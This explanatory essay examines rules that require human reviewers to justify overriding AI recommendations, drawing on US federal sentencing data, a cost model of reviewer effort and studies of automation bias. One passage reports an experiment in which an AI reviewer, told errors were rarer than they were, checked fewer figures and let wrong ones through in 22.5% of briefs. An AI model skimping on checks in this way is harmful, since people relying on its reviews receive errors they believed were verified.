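# Requiring reasons to override AI recommendations and its effect on human oversight

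## What a duty to give reasons for an override is

A duty to give reasons for an override is a rule that requires anyone who rejects the recommendation of a guideline or computer system to explain why. Organisations adopt such rules when they want a standard answer in most cases but still want a person to catch the exceptions. American courts have followed one for decades, and public offices now apply similar rules to AI systems.

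A duty to give reasons for an override requires a reviewer to explain any decision that differs from an AI system's recommendation. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office might review a claim that an AI system has recommended refusing. The caseworker can accept the refusal by clicking a button, but to grant the claim they have to fill in a text box explaining what the system got wrong. An immigration-enforcement tool at Britain's Home Office works in much this way. The duty is one-sided because only an override needs an explanation. A two-sided duty would require reasons whichever way the reviewer decided.

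The dispute about these rules is whether the text box makes the caseworker think harder or makes the caseworker click.

### The five parts of a rule

Anyone drafting a rule that requires reasons for overrides has to settle five things. The first is the trigger, meaning which decisions need an explanation. It could be every override, for example, or only those that grant money, or only those beyond a certain size. The second is who explains, which is usually the reviewer, though some agencies also require a supervisor's approval. The third is the form, which can be a drop-down menu, a written paragraph or a statement in open court. The fourth is the standard for how good the reason has to be, from any reason at all to a specific one that fits the case. The fifth is who reads the reasons, though sometimes nobody does. The reader may be an appeal court with power to reverse the decision, a manager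 who writes performance reviews, or a research office trying to improve the tool.

These choices interact. Having to pick a reason from a menu may deter more overrides, if the choice goes straight to a manager who dislikes them, than having to write a full page for a statistician.

### Federal sentencing as the precedent

The best-documented duty of this kind applies to federal judges in the United States. In 1984, Congress created the U.S. Sentencing Commission, an independent agency within the judicial branch, which published its first guidelines in 1987. For each case, the guidelines recommend a minimum and maximum sentence in months, known as the guideline range.

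A judge finds the sentencing range by working out an offence level and a criminal history category, then looking them up in a table (U.S. Sentencing Commission, 2025). Each type of crime has a base offence level on a 43-level scale. Robbery starts at 20. The judge then adds or subtracts levels for the details of the case: five more if the robber brandished a gun, two more for obstructing justice, two fewer for accepting responsibility. A separate score for past convictions puts the defendant in one of six criminal history categories, with Category I the lowest. The range is where the level and category meet in the table, which has 258 boxes. Level 20 in Category I gives 33 to 41 months. Brandishing a gun raises the level to 25 and the range to 57 to 71 months. If the robber then accepts responsibility, the level falls to 23 and the range to 46 to 57 months. A defendant at level 20 with the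 worst record, Category VI, faces 70 to 87 months.

A judge can sentence outside that range in two ways. A departure rests on a ground that the guidelines recognise, such as help the defendant gave to prosecutors. A variance rests on the general sentencing statute, an option judges have had since 2005, when the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory. Departures are now largely obsolete. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Annual Report* explains that judges had come to rely on variances instead, and that the Commission removed departures as a separate step, effective November 2025.

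The governing statute, the U.S. Code's *Imposition of a sentence* (2020), supplies all five parts of a rule:

| Part | Federal sentencing |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A sentence outside the guideline range |
| Who explains | The sentencing judge |
| Form | Aloud in open court, and again on a written form |
| Standard | A "specific reason", stated "with specificity" |
| Readers | The Sentencing Commission and the probation system; the Bureau of Prisons if the sentence includes prison |

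Appeal courts read the reasons too, when a party appeals.

Judges must give some reason in open court for every sentence, but they must explain more when they depart from the sentencing guidelines. Even within the guideline range, they must say why they chose a particular point if the range spans more than 24 months. In *Rita v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a judge "may say less" when following the guidelines in a typical case, though a judge should normally explain the rejection of any serious argument for a different sentence. The difference is clearer on the written statement of reasons (SOR). According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Completing the SOR Form* (2025), a judge who stays within a narrow range ticks one box. In *United States v. Pruitt*, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described such a form, on which the trial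 judge had ticked a statement that the sentence was within the range and that there was no reason to depart. Only a judge who goes outside the range must complete the section on reasons.

Even that section consists mostly of tick-boxes, with an "Other" line for anything the list omits. The written part of the duty therefore requires less than the phrase "with specificity" suggests, and any effect the duty has must come largely from the open-court explanation and from the readers.

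Sentencing is a useful precedent because it is so well documented. Courts must send the form to the Commission within 30 days of judgment, along with the charges, any plea agreement and the presentence report, which is a probation officer's account of the crime and the defendant. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* covers 66,662 cases from one year and tracks 6,159 appeal decisions, and the Commission publishes the data with names removed. No agency using AI recommendations is known to publish anything comparable. Congress and the courts also tightened and loosened the duty several times while the Commission was collecting data.

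The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range*, a table for fiscal year 2025, puts 51.5% of sentences within the range, which implies an override rate of 48.5%. However, about half of those overrides were reductions that the prosecution had proposed or supported. Judges went below the range without the prosecution's backing in about 19% of cases, and above it in about 5%. The table also counts some cases as variances although the judge gave no reason, so the duty alone does not ensure that judges give reasons.

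### How far the comparison with AI holds

A sentencing judge, like the benefits caseworker, starts from an answer that somebody else's system produced, has legal authority to reject it, and leaves a record of doing so. In *A Replacement for Justitia's Scales*, Donohue (2019) analyses the sentencing guidelines alongside machine-learning risk scores because both are attempts to control judges' discretion.

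Most of the differences make overriding easier for judges. Federal judges hold office for life, so no manager can punish them for overriding too often. Job advisors in Poland had no such protection. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, each with its own level of support, and advisors had formal authority to change the category. But according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), advisors had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

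A judge also hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer argue about the number, and must rule on any part of the presentence report that they dispute. The caseworker often has only a file and nobody to argue with. A judge can also follow the guidelines' logic. Anyone who thinks 57 months is too long for a first robbery can see that the gun added five levels and say why five is too many in this case. A large language model has billions of parameters, and the EDPS notes that even experts struggle to interpret how it works. Donohue partly counters that federal judges explain themselves so briefly that they are nearly black boxes too. That is a fair complaint on a defendant's behalf, but it doesn't help a reviewer work out where an AI recommendation came from.

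If a duty to explain changes the behaviour of judges, who are so well protected and well informed, it should affect caseworkers more. This inference is reasonable but uncertain, because judges answer to appeal courts that can reverse them in public and most caseworkers do not.

Sentencing has two other limits as evidence. First, nobody can check afterwards whether 33 months was the correct sentence, in the way that a biopsy can check a scan. Sentencing data can therefore show whether a duty to give reasons changes how often judges override, but much less about whether their decisions improve. Second, judges help to produce the recommendation, since they settle the offence level. A judge who finds the range too harsh may resolve a doubtful fact in the defendant's favour, lower the offence level by two and sentence "within range". The override rate therefore misses some disagreement.

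### Agreement, deference and automation bias

The fear about requiring reasons only for overrides is that reviewers will keep the power to override but no longer catch wrong recommendations. This is hard to spot from the outside because good review can leave the same record.

Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer who studies every file and never errs will override exactly those 50, a rate of 5%. The other 950 decisions are warranted agreement, meaning the reviewer checked the recommendation and it was right. A reviewer who overrides 50 files at random also has a 5% override rate, but catches only two or three of the errors on average. If the system improves until only five recommendations are wrong, the careful reviewer's override rate drops to 0.5%, and on a dashboard that reviewer would look to a manager like someone who has stopped reading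 the files.

Police in Spain use the VioGén system to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS comments that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about how independent the officers' judgment was. To resolve those doubts, one would also need to know how often VioGén was wrong and whether officers overrode it in those cases.

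Deference is the unhealthy kind of agreement, in which a person follows a recommendation because it was made, without judging whether it is right. One well-studied cause is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system and scrutinise less for oneself. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the system raised no alert. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice despite having contrary evidence at hand. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions beside them. Their accuracy fell significantly where the suggestion was wrong, whatever their level of experience. Green reports that training reduces automation bias somewhat but does not eliminate it.

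Automation bias can lead a reviewer to accept a wrong recommendation even when overriding it takes a single click. A duty to give reasons only for overrides can lead to the same result in a different way. The reviewer suspects an error but accepts the recommendation anyway, because explaining an override takes time and other cases are waiting. After enough of these decisions, the reviewer may stop looking for errors, since there is little point in finding them without acting on them. An agency that sees only a low override rate cannot tell which of the two causes is responsible, and they call for different remedies. Better training might reduce automation bias, for example, but it would not make overrides quicker to explain.

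### How much rests on the power to override

Green collected 41 policy documents from around the world that prescribe or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, as the European Union's data protection law does. Fourteen stress that a human must keep discretion. Seven go further and ask for "meaningful" human input. Green sought out documents on two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, so these proportions matter less than what the documents have in common.

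They all rely on a person who can overrule the system. Many of the laws on solely automated decisions let the affected person request a human review afterwards, which is useful only if the reviewer is prepared to change the result. All ten documents on American risk tools cite discretion as the safeguard. Northpointe, the company that developed the COMPAS score for predicting rearrest, told staff to override the computed risk where appropriate, and Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing on the understanding that they would exercise their own judgment. None of the seven policies on "meaningful" input defines the word, but under all of them the reviewer needs the competence and authority to override.

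Green thinks this reliance is misplaced. Most of the research in the article found that people are poor judges of when an algorithm is wrong, and that they reject good recommendations and accept bad ones. Oversight policies then create a false sense of security and shift blame from the officials who bought the system to the employee who used it. European and British guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated, so a careful reviewer working with an accurate tool would fail that test.

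Green's own evidence includes an exception. An evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a risk score for child-welfare calls in Pennsylvania, found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Allegheny County requires written justification and a supervisor's approval for overrides. Green does not connect the finding to this rule, and the rule may not have applied in that form when the evaluators gathered their data. Still, the case is a reason not to assume that a duty to explain always prevents useful disagreement. Green lists such requirements among the practices that researchers still need to evaluate.

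### The case for reasons, and the worry

The case for requiring reasons is serious. If an official treats someone worse than the recommendation suggests, that person deserves to know why, and an appeal court can do little with a decision that comes without reasons. Requiring reasons also restrains arbitrary overrides, because a reviewer who has to write down a reason may notice that they don't have one. Green cites studies in which American judges overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

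A duty to give reasons can also help whoever issues the recommendations learn from overrides. In its *Guidelines Manual* (2005), the U.S. Sentencing Commission conceded that no single set of guidelines could foresee the whole range of human conduct, and it planned to study when and why judges departed. In his 2012 testimony, *Statement of Henry J. Bemporad*, a federal defender credited judges' variances with giving the Commission overdue feedback on unsound guidelines. Defenders have an interest in lower sentences, but the mechanism is plausible. It works only while people keep overriding, though, and a one-sided duty collects no information about agreements, so the Commission can't learn where judges went along with a guideline out of indifference.

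The worry is that the duty burdens operators who reject a recommendation but not those who accept it. The EDPS report mentions that operators may have to explain a rejection and warns that people will not override if they fear the consequences, but it does not reconcile these points.

Much of the disagreement is about which overrides the duty deters. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations with 50 errors, suppose that reviewers in one office override 100 times, fixing 30 errors and spoiling 70 sound recommendations. A duty that halves both kinds of override loses 15 corrections and prevents 35 mistakes, which leaves the office better off if all mistakes are equally serious. In another office, reviewers override 50 times, fixing 40 errors and spoiling 10 sound recommendations. The same halving there loses 20 corrections and prevents only five mistakes. A duty that deterred only unfounded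 overrides would help in both offices, but reviewers with good objections also have to write reasons, and those with many files waiting may be deterred too.

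## Working out what the duty costs the reviewer

The model below uses invented numbers to illustrate which overrides a duty to give reasons would deter. It compares what the reviewer stands to lose from each choice, including the ten minutes of extra writing that an override would require. It assumes that reviewers weigh these losses calmly, which they often don't.

### When an override is worth it

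Suppose an AI system has recommended refusing a benefits claim, and the caseworker thinks there is a probability *p* that the recommendation is wrong. A wrong outcome harms the caseworker by an amount *L*, which covers anything from a bad conscience to a complaint. A mistaken override brings extra blame, *b*, for having gone against the system. Writing the reasons takes effort, *c*, whether or not the override is right. *L*, *b* and *c* are measured in points, with one point about as unwelcome as five minutes of extra work.

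If the caseworker accepts the recommendation, the average cost is *pL*. If the caseworker overrides it, the average cost is (1 − *p*)(*L* + *b*) + *c*. Overriding is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > (*L* + *b* + *c*) / (2*L* + *b*)

With *L* at 10 points, the thresholds are:

| Extra blame (*b*) | Cost of writing reasons (*c*) | Caseworker overrides when *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
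| 0 | 2 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.68 |

A caseworker who faces no blame and has nothing to write goes with whichever answer seems more likely. Ten minutes of writing raises the threshold for overriding to 60%, so a caseworker who thinks the refusal is 55% likely to be wrong lets it stand.

A caseworker who is certain of an error has no blame to fear, so the threshold stays below 1 however large *b* becomes. But they must still write the reasons, so once *c* reaches *L*, they will accept a recommendation that they know to be wrong. *L* is the caseworker's own loss from an error, not the claimant's, so it can be well below 10. For a temporary worker who will never hear of the claimant again, *L* might be 2, and ten minutes of writing would then be enough to rule out every override. For someone who takes errors very seriously, with *L* at 100, the same ten minutes raises the threshold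 only from 0.50 to 0.51. The duty therefore has the most effect on reviewers who were already indifferent to errors.

Designers of clinical software worry about much smaller demands on a reviewer's time. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a blueprint for recording how clinicians respond to AI recommendations, warns that even 10 seconds of structured input is intolerable on a platform that handles dozens of recommendations an hour. This is a design judgment, not a measurement. In the model, 10 seconds barely changes the threshold if *L* is 10. The warning makes more sense if *L* is tiny for most routine recommendations, or if each second is much more of a burden to a clinician with a queue of patients than to a caseworker.

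### Blame, and recommendations that change preferences

Some experimental evidence suggests that *b* is above zero. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) asked American adults, German adults and German doctors to judge a fictional doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. They varied whether the AI system recommended the standard dose and whether the doctor followed the AI's advice. The Americans rated a doctor who gave the standard dose 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the AI had recommended it and 5.03 if the doctor had gone against the AI. For a nonstandard dose, the ratings were 5.16 and 4.74. In both comparisons, going against the AI lowered the rating by 0.42 points, though the treatment and the bad result were the same. In each German group, only one of the two gaps was statistically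 significant.

That penalty is modest and comes from a single hypothetical case. A reviewer may also face no net blame for an override that returns a case to normal practice. Participants judged a doctor who rejected nonstandard advice about as reasonable as one who accepted it, because rejecting it meant giving the usual dose.

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) presents a formal model centered on blame. A decision-maker chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as jailing or releasing a defendant, and expects an additional loss from any mistake made by going against the recommendation. The recommendation therefore changes their preferences as well as their beliefs. If both kinds of mistake carry a loss of *L* and the additional loss is *b*, the decision-maker's threshold is the one above with *c* set to zero. An extension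 of the model adds a flat loss for any deviation, which corresponds to *c*.

They prove that a larger *b* never makes people follow recommendations less, and never improves decisions by the standards of whoever set up the system. This is because the decision-maker knows things the algorithm doesn't, and that knowledge goes unused when they defer. The harm is greatest in doubtful cases, and in some settings the organisation would do better to show no recommendation.

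McLaughlin and Spiess trace the additional loss partly to audits, malpractice suits and performance reviews. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) reports evidence from bail courts that recommendations change the consequences judges face for errors. But the loss can also come from loss aversion, where people treat the recommendation as a reference point and mind falling short of it more than they enjoy beating it. Someone who weighs such losses one and a half times as heavily as gains behaves as if *b* were 5 when *L* is 10. So *b* may stay above zero even in an office that never punishes a mistaken override.

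The size of *b* can also depend on the direction of the override. Everyone can see the mistake if a judge releases a defendant against advice and the defendant commits a crime, but nobody finds out if a judge jails a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble. With *c* at 2, the judge might need to be 68% sure before overriding towards release but only 60% sure before overriding towards jail. A duty that applies equally to both kinds of override would then operate alongside an existing bias towards harshness.

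The result that a larger *b* never helps depends on the reviewer judging *p* well and wanting what the organisation wants. McLaughlin and Spiess concede that if the reviewer and the organisation already disagree about how bad each mistake is, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions. It can also help when the reviewer is overconfident. Suppose that when a reviewer feels 55% sure of an error, there is an error only 40% of the time. Raising the threshold to 0.6 stops those overrides, and the office is better off without them. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

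One remedy that doesn't change the reviewer's burden is to make fewer recommendations. McLaughlin and Spiess show that an algorithm can improve final decisions by making a recommendation only when it is very likely to do better than the unaided person. In a follow-up, *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024), they had people make 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with the help of different algorithms. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they follow advice only when unsure, outperforming both unaided people and any of the algorithms alone. So following a recommendation does little harm when the reviewer had little to add.

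### Asking for reasons both ways

Under a two-sided duty, the caseworker pays *c* for accepting the recommendation as well as for overriding it. The cost appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, which leaves

*p* > (*L* + *b*) / (2*L* + *b*)

With *b* at 5, the threshold falls from 0.68 to 0.60. It stays above 0.50 because requiring reasons for accepting as well as overriding doesn't reduce blame. To close the rest of the gap, an agency would have to change what happens to people whose overrides turn out badly.

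The cancellation also requires both explanations to take the same effort. If the caseworker can justify acceptance by pasting in "I agree with the assessment" (0.2 points of effort), while an override still needs a proper paragraph (2 points), a difference of 1.8 points remains. With no blame, the threshold is then 0.59, hardly lower than under the one-sided duty.

If each written reason takes ten minutes, requiring one for all of 1,000 decisions takes about 167 hours, while requiring one only for the 100 that override the AI takes about 17. This difference is probably the best practical argument for requiring reasons only for overrides. It also means that requiring reasons for both accepting and overriding recommendations makes more sense for a sample of cases, or for the most serious ones, than for every case.

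The arithmetic also treats writing only as a burden, though it may make people think. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), students who had to justify their choices about AI writing suggestions had roughly 73% lower odds of accepting a flawed suggestion than students who only made a selection. Their acceptance of sound suggestions did not change significantly. If caseworkers responded similarly, a two-sided duty would improve their estimates of *p* as well as even out the burden. But a caseworker on the eightieth file of the week has less patience than a student reviewing eight suggestions.

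### Whether to open the file at all

We have assumed so far that the caseworker already has a view about the recommendation. Usually they have to read the file to form one, and they can decide not to read it.

Let reading the file cost *k*, and suppose it turns up a definite error with probability *q*. Correcting the error saves the caseworker *L* but costs *c* in writing. Reading is worthwhile only when

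*q*(*L* − *c*) > *k*

Suppose *q* = 0.1, *L* = 10 and *k* = 0.9, so one recommendation in ten is wrong and reading takes about four and a half minutes. With no duty, the average gain from reading is 1 point, slightly more than *k*, so the caseworker reads. With a duty that sets *c* at 2, the gain drops to 0.8, which is less than *k*, so the caseworker stops reading.

A caseworker who had found a definite error would still have corrected it, since ten minutes of writing is a small burden compared with a loss of 10. But the duty to write reasons made it not quite worth the effort to check whether there was an error in the first place. The caseworkers could therefore truthfully tell their managers that the text box had never stopped them from correcting a mistake.

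Under a two-sided duty with equal effort, *c* cancels here as well, and the caseworker goes back to reading. If the caseworker pastes in the reasons for accepting, *c* doesn't cancel, and the gain is 0.82, still short of the 0.9 needed.

A more accurate AI has the same effect without any duty to explain. If the error rate falls from 10% to 8%, the gain from reading falls to 0.8, as it did when *c* rose to 2. At an error rate of 10%, the caseworker reads 1,000 files and corrects 100 errors. At 8%, they read nothing and 80 errors go through, so the more accurate AI leads to worse final decisions. Not reading makes sense for the caseworker, because 900 points of reading would prevent only 800 points of loss, but it doesn't make sense for claimants if a wrongful refusal harms them far more than it harms the caseworker. If an office introduced a duty to explain in the same month as a better model,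 it could not tell from its override rate which change had stopped people reading.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) derives a similar cut-off for people who check AI drafts and can choose how long to spend checking. Checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below the average time needed to find an error, divided by the difference between the time lost if it is missed and the time needed to repair it. If an error takes 5 minutes to find and 10 to repair, and a missed error wastes 600 minutes, the cut-off is about 0.85%. Time spent explaining the repair would add to the repair time, and in this example another 20 minutes raises the cut-off only to 0.88%. But if the worker personally expects to lose only 60 minutes from a missed error, the cut-off starts at 10% and the same 20 minutes raises it to nearly 17%. As long as checking is worthwhile, a worker in Lijo's model who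 knows the true error rate lets errors through at exactly the cut-off rate, so a higher cut-off means more missed errors.

Reviewers act on the error rate they believe in, which may be wrong. When Lijo had an AI model check AI-written briefs against company filings and told it the true error rate, it checked either everything or nothing, and it switched between the two close to the point where checking broke even. When Lijo told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. This was an experiment on an AI reviewer whose instructions stated the costs, so it shows that the logic is coherent but not that people follow it. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a related conclusion for human workers by mathematics alone: people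 who overrate the AI can reduce their effort so much that a more capable system lowers joint performance.

An employer could try to restore effort by rewarding accurate decisions, which raises *L*. But if *q* falls from 10% to 1%, the *L* needed to make reading worthwhile rises from 9 points to 90, even with no duty. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result: under any scheme that pays people only for observed accuracy, the payment needed to maintain their effort grows without limit as AI errors become rarer. The paper proposes planting known errors among the real cases, which raises *q*, and paying a bonus for catching them. With a real error rate of 8% and no duty, seeding just over 1% of the files would make reading worthwhile again, provided that missing a seeded error mattered as much to the caseworker as missing a real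 one. With a duty and *c* at 2, the agency would have to seed about 3.5% of the files, roughly three times as many, to get the same attention.

### One override rate, two results

The threshold and the decision to read lead to different predictions about which overrides disappear. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong. Without a duty to give reasons, reviewers override 60 of the wrong ones and 45 of the right ones. That leaves 85 errors, 40 that they missed and 45 that they introduced. The duty then cuts overrides from 105 to 60.

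| | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right recommendations overridden | Override rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | 60 | 45 | 10.5% | 85 |
| Duty, weak overrides drop out | 50 | 10 | 6% | 60 |
| Duty, all kinds drop equally | 34 | 26 | 6% | 92 |

If reviewers stop making the weak overrides, the duty removes 25 errors. If they cut all kinds equally, it adds seven, and review then leaves only eight fewer errors per 1,000 cases than the AI alone. The override rate is 6% in both cases. If the 60 remaining overrides can be any subset of the original 105, the number of errors left could be anywhere from 40 to 130.

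A higher threshold pushes towards the better result because it removes the overrides that reviewers felt least sure about. Stephenson (2006), in *A Costly Signaling Theory of "Hard Look" Judicial Review*, makes a similar argument about courts that judge a government decision by the quality of its explanation. If a good explanation takes effort, a government that provides one shows that it values the policy highly, which gives some reassurance to a court that broadly shares its aims. A supervisor could likewise infer from a page of reasons that the reviewer cared enough about the override to write them. In some experiments, requiring reasons did filter out weak overrides.

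The better result, however, requires reviewers to be badly overconfident about their weakest cases. Of the 45 overrides that disappear, 10 were good and 35 were bad, so only 22% were right. Yet a reviewer who faces no blame and has nothing to write overrides only when an error seems more likely than not. If the reviewers' estimates had been accurate, the overrides made when they put the chance of an error between 0.5 and 0.6 would have been right slightly more often than wrong, and losing them would have made outcomes slightly worse. The case for a one-sided duty as a filter therefore depends on reviewers overrating their doubts about the AI, which an agency can check before it writes the rule.

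Reviewers who stop opening files make the worse result more likely, because an unread file could have contained anything. Variation in *c*, the burden of writing reasons, also makes it more likely. One reviewer may have a quiet afternoon while another has a long queue. If both are 65% sure of an error, and the burden is 2 points for the first and 4 for the second, only the first overrides, so the filter has selected for spare time. It can also select for what is easy to put into words. A missing payslip takes one line to explain, while a sense that the claimant's story is coherent takes a page and may still look weak to a manager.

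Where the right answer can be established later, an agency can recheck the 60 overrides to find out which result it has. In the better case 50 were right, and in the worse case 34.

### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the feedback that overrides give to whoever issues the recommendations. *Learning from Disagreement* proposes collecting this feedback by linking each override to what later happened to the patient. When a reviewer fails to make a good override, the harm may extend beyond one wrong outcome, because the same fault can recur in every similar case. Reviewers may also fail to learn. Qi and Wang cite a model by De Véricourt and Gurkan in which people who supervise a machine may never discover whether it is better than they are, partly because they don't experiment enough. A caseworker who has stopped reading files can't notice when the error rate goes back up.

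The formula also assumes that anyone who reads the file will find the error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. As the AI improves and its errors become rarer, a caseworker who keeps reading may therefore catch a smaller share of them, so reading would be even less worthwhile than the formula implies.

Professional pride is harder to fit in. Some experts may enjoy being right when the computer is wrong, which would make *b* negative for them. Others hate being corrected in public. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) examines tennis umpires before and after the introduction of Hawk-Eye review, which allowed a ball-tracking system to correct their calls. After the change, the adjusted share of marginal balls that umpires called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. They made fewer mistakes on balls that had landed in and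 more on balls that had landed out. They did not have to write reasons, and the system could correct a bad call within seconds, so presumably they found it more embarrassing to be corrected for wrongly calling a ball out than for wrongly calling one in.

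## Estimating the effect from federal sentencing, 1987 to 2025

If overriding a recommendation becomes harder, people should do it less. Federal sentencing offers a rough test of this prediction, because Congress and the Supreme Court have several times changed how hard it is for a judge to leave the guideline range. As predicted, judges overrode the guidelines less often after Congress made it harder in April 2003, and more often after the Supreme Court undid much of that change in January 2005. In drug cases, the 2003 fall in overrides was about five percentage points. The published figures show a fall nearly twice as large, but the Sentencing Commission changed its way of counting at about the same time.

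### How the rule changed

Under the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which took effect with the first guidelines in 1987, a judge could sentence outside the guideline range only after finding an aggravating or mitigating circumstance that the Sentencing Commission had not adequately considered when it wrote the guidelines. A judge who thought five extra offense levels were too many for brandishing a gun could not depart for that reason, because the Commission had already considered guns.

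The Act also required judges to explain departures more fully than sentences within the range. If the range was 46 to 57 months, a judge who chose 46 needed to give only a general explanation in open court, while one who chose 45 needed a recognised ground and a "specific reason". The extra duty to explain sentences within ranges wider than 24 months affected only long sentences, since such ranges start at about 100 months.

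In *Koon v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court told appeal courts to defer to the trial judge and to reverse a departure only for an abuse of discretion, partly because trial judges are better placed to tell whether a case is unusual. Judges still had to give reasons for departing. In the model above, *Koon* therefore lowered the expected blame for an override but did not change the effort of writing reasons.

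Congress then went the other way. The PROTECT Act of April 2003 was mainly a child-protection statute, but its sentencing provisions, known as the Feeney Amendment, covered far more than crimes against children. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Continuing Impact of United States v. Booker on Federal Sentencing* (2012), Congress was worried that a rising rate of downward departures was undermining uniform sentencing. The Act made several changes at once:

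- Judges had to put their specific reasons for a departure in the written judgment as well as stating them in court.
- Appeal courts had to review departures afresh, without deferring to the trial judge, and to consider whether the stated reasons were adequate.
- Courts had to send their sentencing paperwork to the Commission, and the judiciary committees of Congress could ask to see it.
- The Commission had to make departures substantially rarer. In October 2003 it banned some grounds for departing and narrowed others.

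A judge who wanted to depart from the guidelines in 2004 therefore had to write more, for more readers, and had fewer permitted grounds and a greater risk of reversal.

In *United States v. Booker* (2005), the Supreme Court held that the binding guidelines violated the right to a jury trial because they let judges raise the maximum sentence based on facts that no jury had found. To remedy this, it struck out the provision that bound judges to the range and the one that set the standard for appeals. Appeal courts would now ask only whether a sentence was reasonable. The Court left in place the duty to state specific reasons in writing.

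Three rulings in 2007 clarified how judges should use the guidelines and how appeal courts should review sentences. *Rita v. United States* let judges say less when they follow the guidelines and allowed appeal courts to presume that a sentence within the range is reasonable. *Gall v. United States* required judges to calculate the range, consider any departures, and then weigh the general factors in the sentencing statute. Under *Gall*, appeal courts must defer to trial judges on all sentences, inside or outside the range, but a large deviation should have a fuller justification than a small one. *Kimbrough v. United States*, decided the same day as *Gall*, allowed judges to reject a guideline because they disagreed with the policy behind it. The guideline in that case treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder.

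Most recently, the Commission removed most departures in November 2025. Fiscal year 2025 ended a month earlier, so none of the figures below reflect this change.

The Commission divides its statistics for 1996 to 2011 into four periods, each named after the ruling or statute that began it.

| Period | Was the range binding? | Reasons for leaving it | Review on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Koon* (June 1996 to April 2003) | Yes | Specific, in court | Deferential |
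| PROTECT Act (May 2003 to June 2004) | Yes, with fewer exceptions from October 2003 | Specific, in court and in the written judgment | Afresh |
| *Booker* (January 2005 to December 2007) | No | Specific, in court and in writing | For reasonableness |
| *Gall* (December 2007 to September 2011) | No | As before, and fuller for larger deviations | Deferential |

The second half of 2004 is left out because the Supreme Court struck down a sentence under a state's guidelines in *Blakely v. Washington* that June, and until *Booker* nobody knew whether the federal guidelines would survive.

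### What judges did

During the *Gall* period, judges sentenced 53.9% of all defendants within the range. Another 26.8% received a lower sentence at the prosecution's request, and 17.4% received one on the judge's own initiative. Across all crimes, the within-range rate was highest under the PROTECT Act and fell in each of the next two periods.

Rates for a single type of crime make a better comparison, because the mix of cases changed greatly over these years. The U.S. Sentencing Commission gives the following percentages for two common types.

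| | *Koon* | PROTECT Act | *Booker* | *Gall* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug trafficking: within range | 55.8 | 63.3 | 53.7 | 47.8 |
| Drug trafficking: judge-initiated reductions | 14.2 | 4.7 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| Firearms: within range | 75.1 | 79.7 | 70.6 | 62.9 |
| Firearms: judge-initiated reductions | 11.9 | 6.5 | 14.6 | 21.1 |

In these figures, judge-initiated reductions in drug cases fell by two-thirds after the PROTECT Act, in large part because the Commission changed how it counted them. Before the Act, it attributed every reduction to the judge unless it was for "substantial assistance", meaning help the defendant gave to prosecutors. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Statistical Analysis of Federal Sentencing Data* (2012), the reasons given for about 40% of these other reductions in fiscal 2001 included some benefit to the government, such as a plea agreement. The Commission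 began to reclassify such cases in late 2002 and had fully switched to the new method by fiscal 2004. The first column of the table therefore counts some of the prosecutors' decisions as the judges'.

Applying the old, cruder definition to every period undoes most of this for drug cases. Under the PROTECT Act, 4.7% of drug defendants received a judge-initiated reduction, 1.0% received one through a fast-track plea programme and 3.7% received another kind that the prosecution supported. The total, 9.4%, can be compared with the 14.2% of the *Koon* period, which makes the fall 4.8 points rather than the 9.5 shown in the table. On the same definition, the rate rises to 19.6% in the *Booker* period and 27.0% in the *Gall* period.

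For drug cases, the within-range rate rose by 7.5 points under the Act. This rate doesn't depend on who is credited with a reduction, but 2.3 of those points came from fewer reductions for substantial assistance, which prosecutors normally have to request. A rise in agreement with the guidelines can therefore overstate how much the judges themselves changed.

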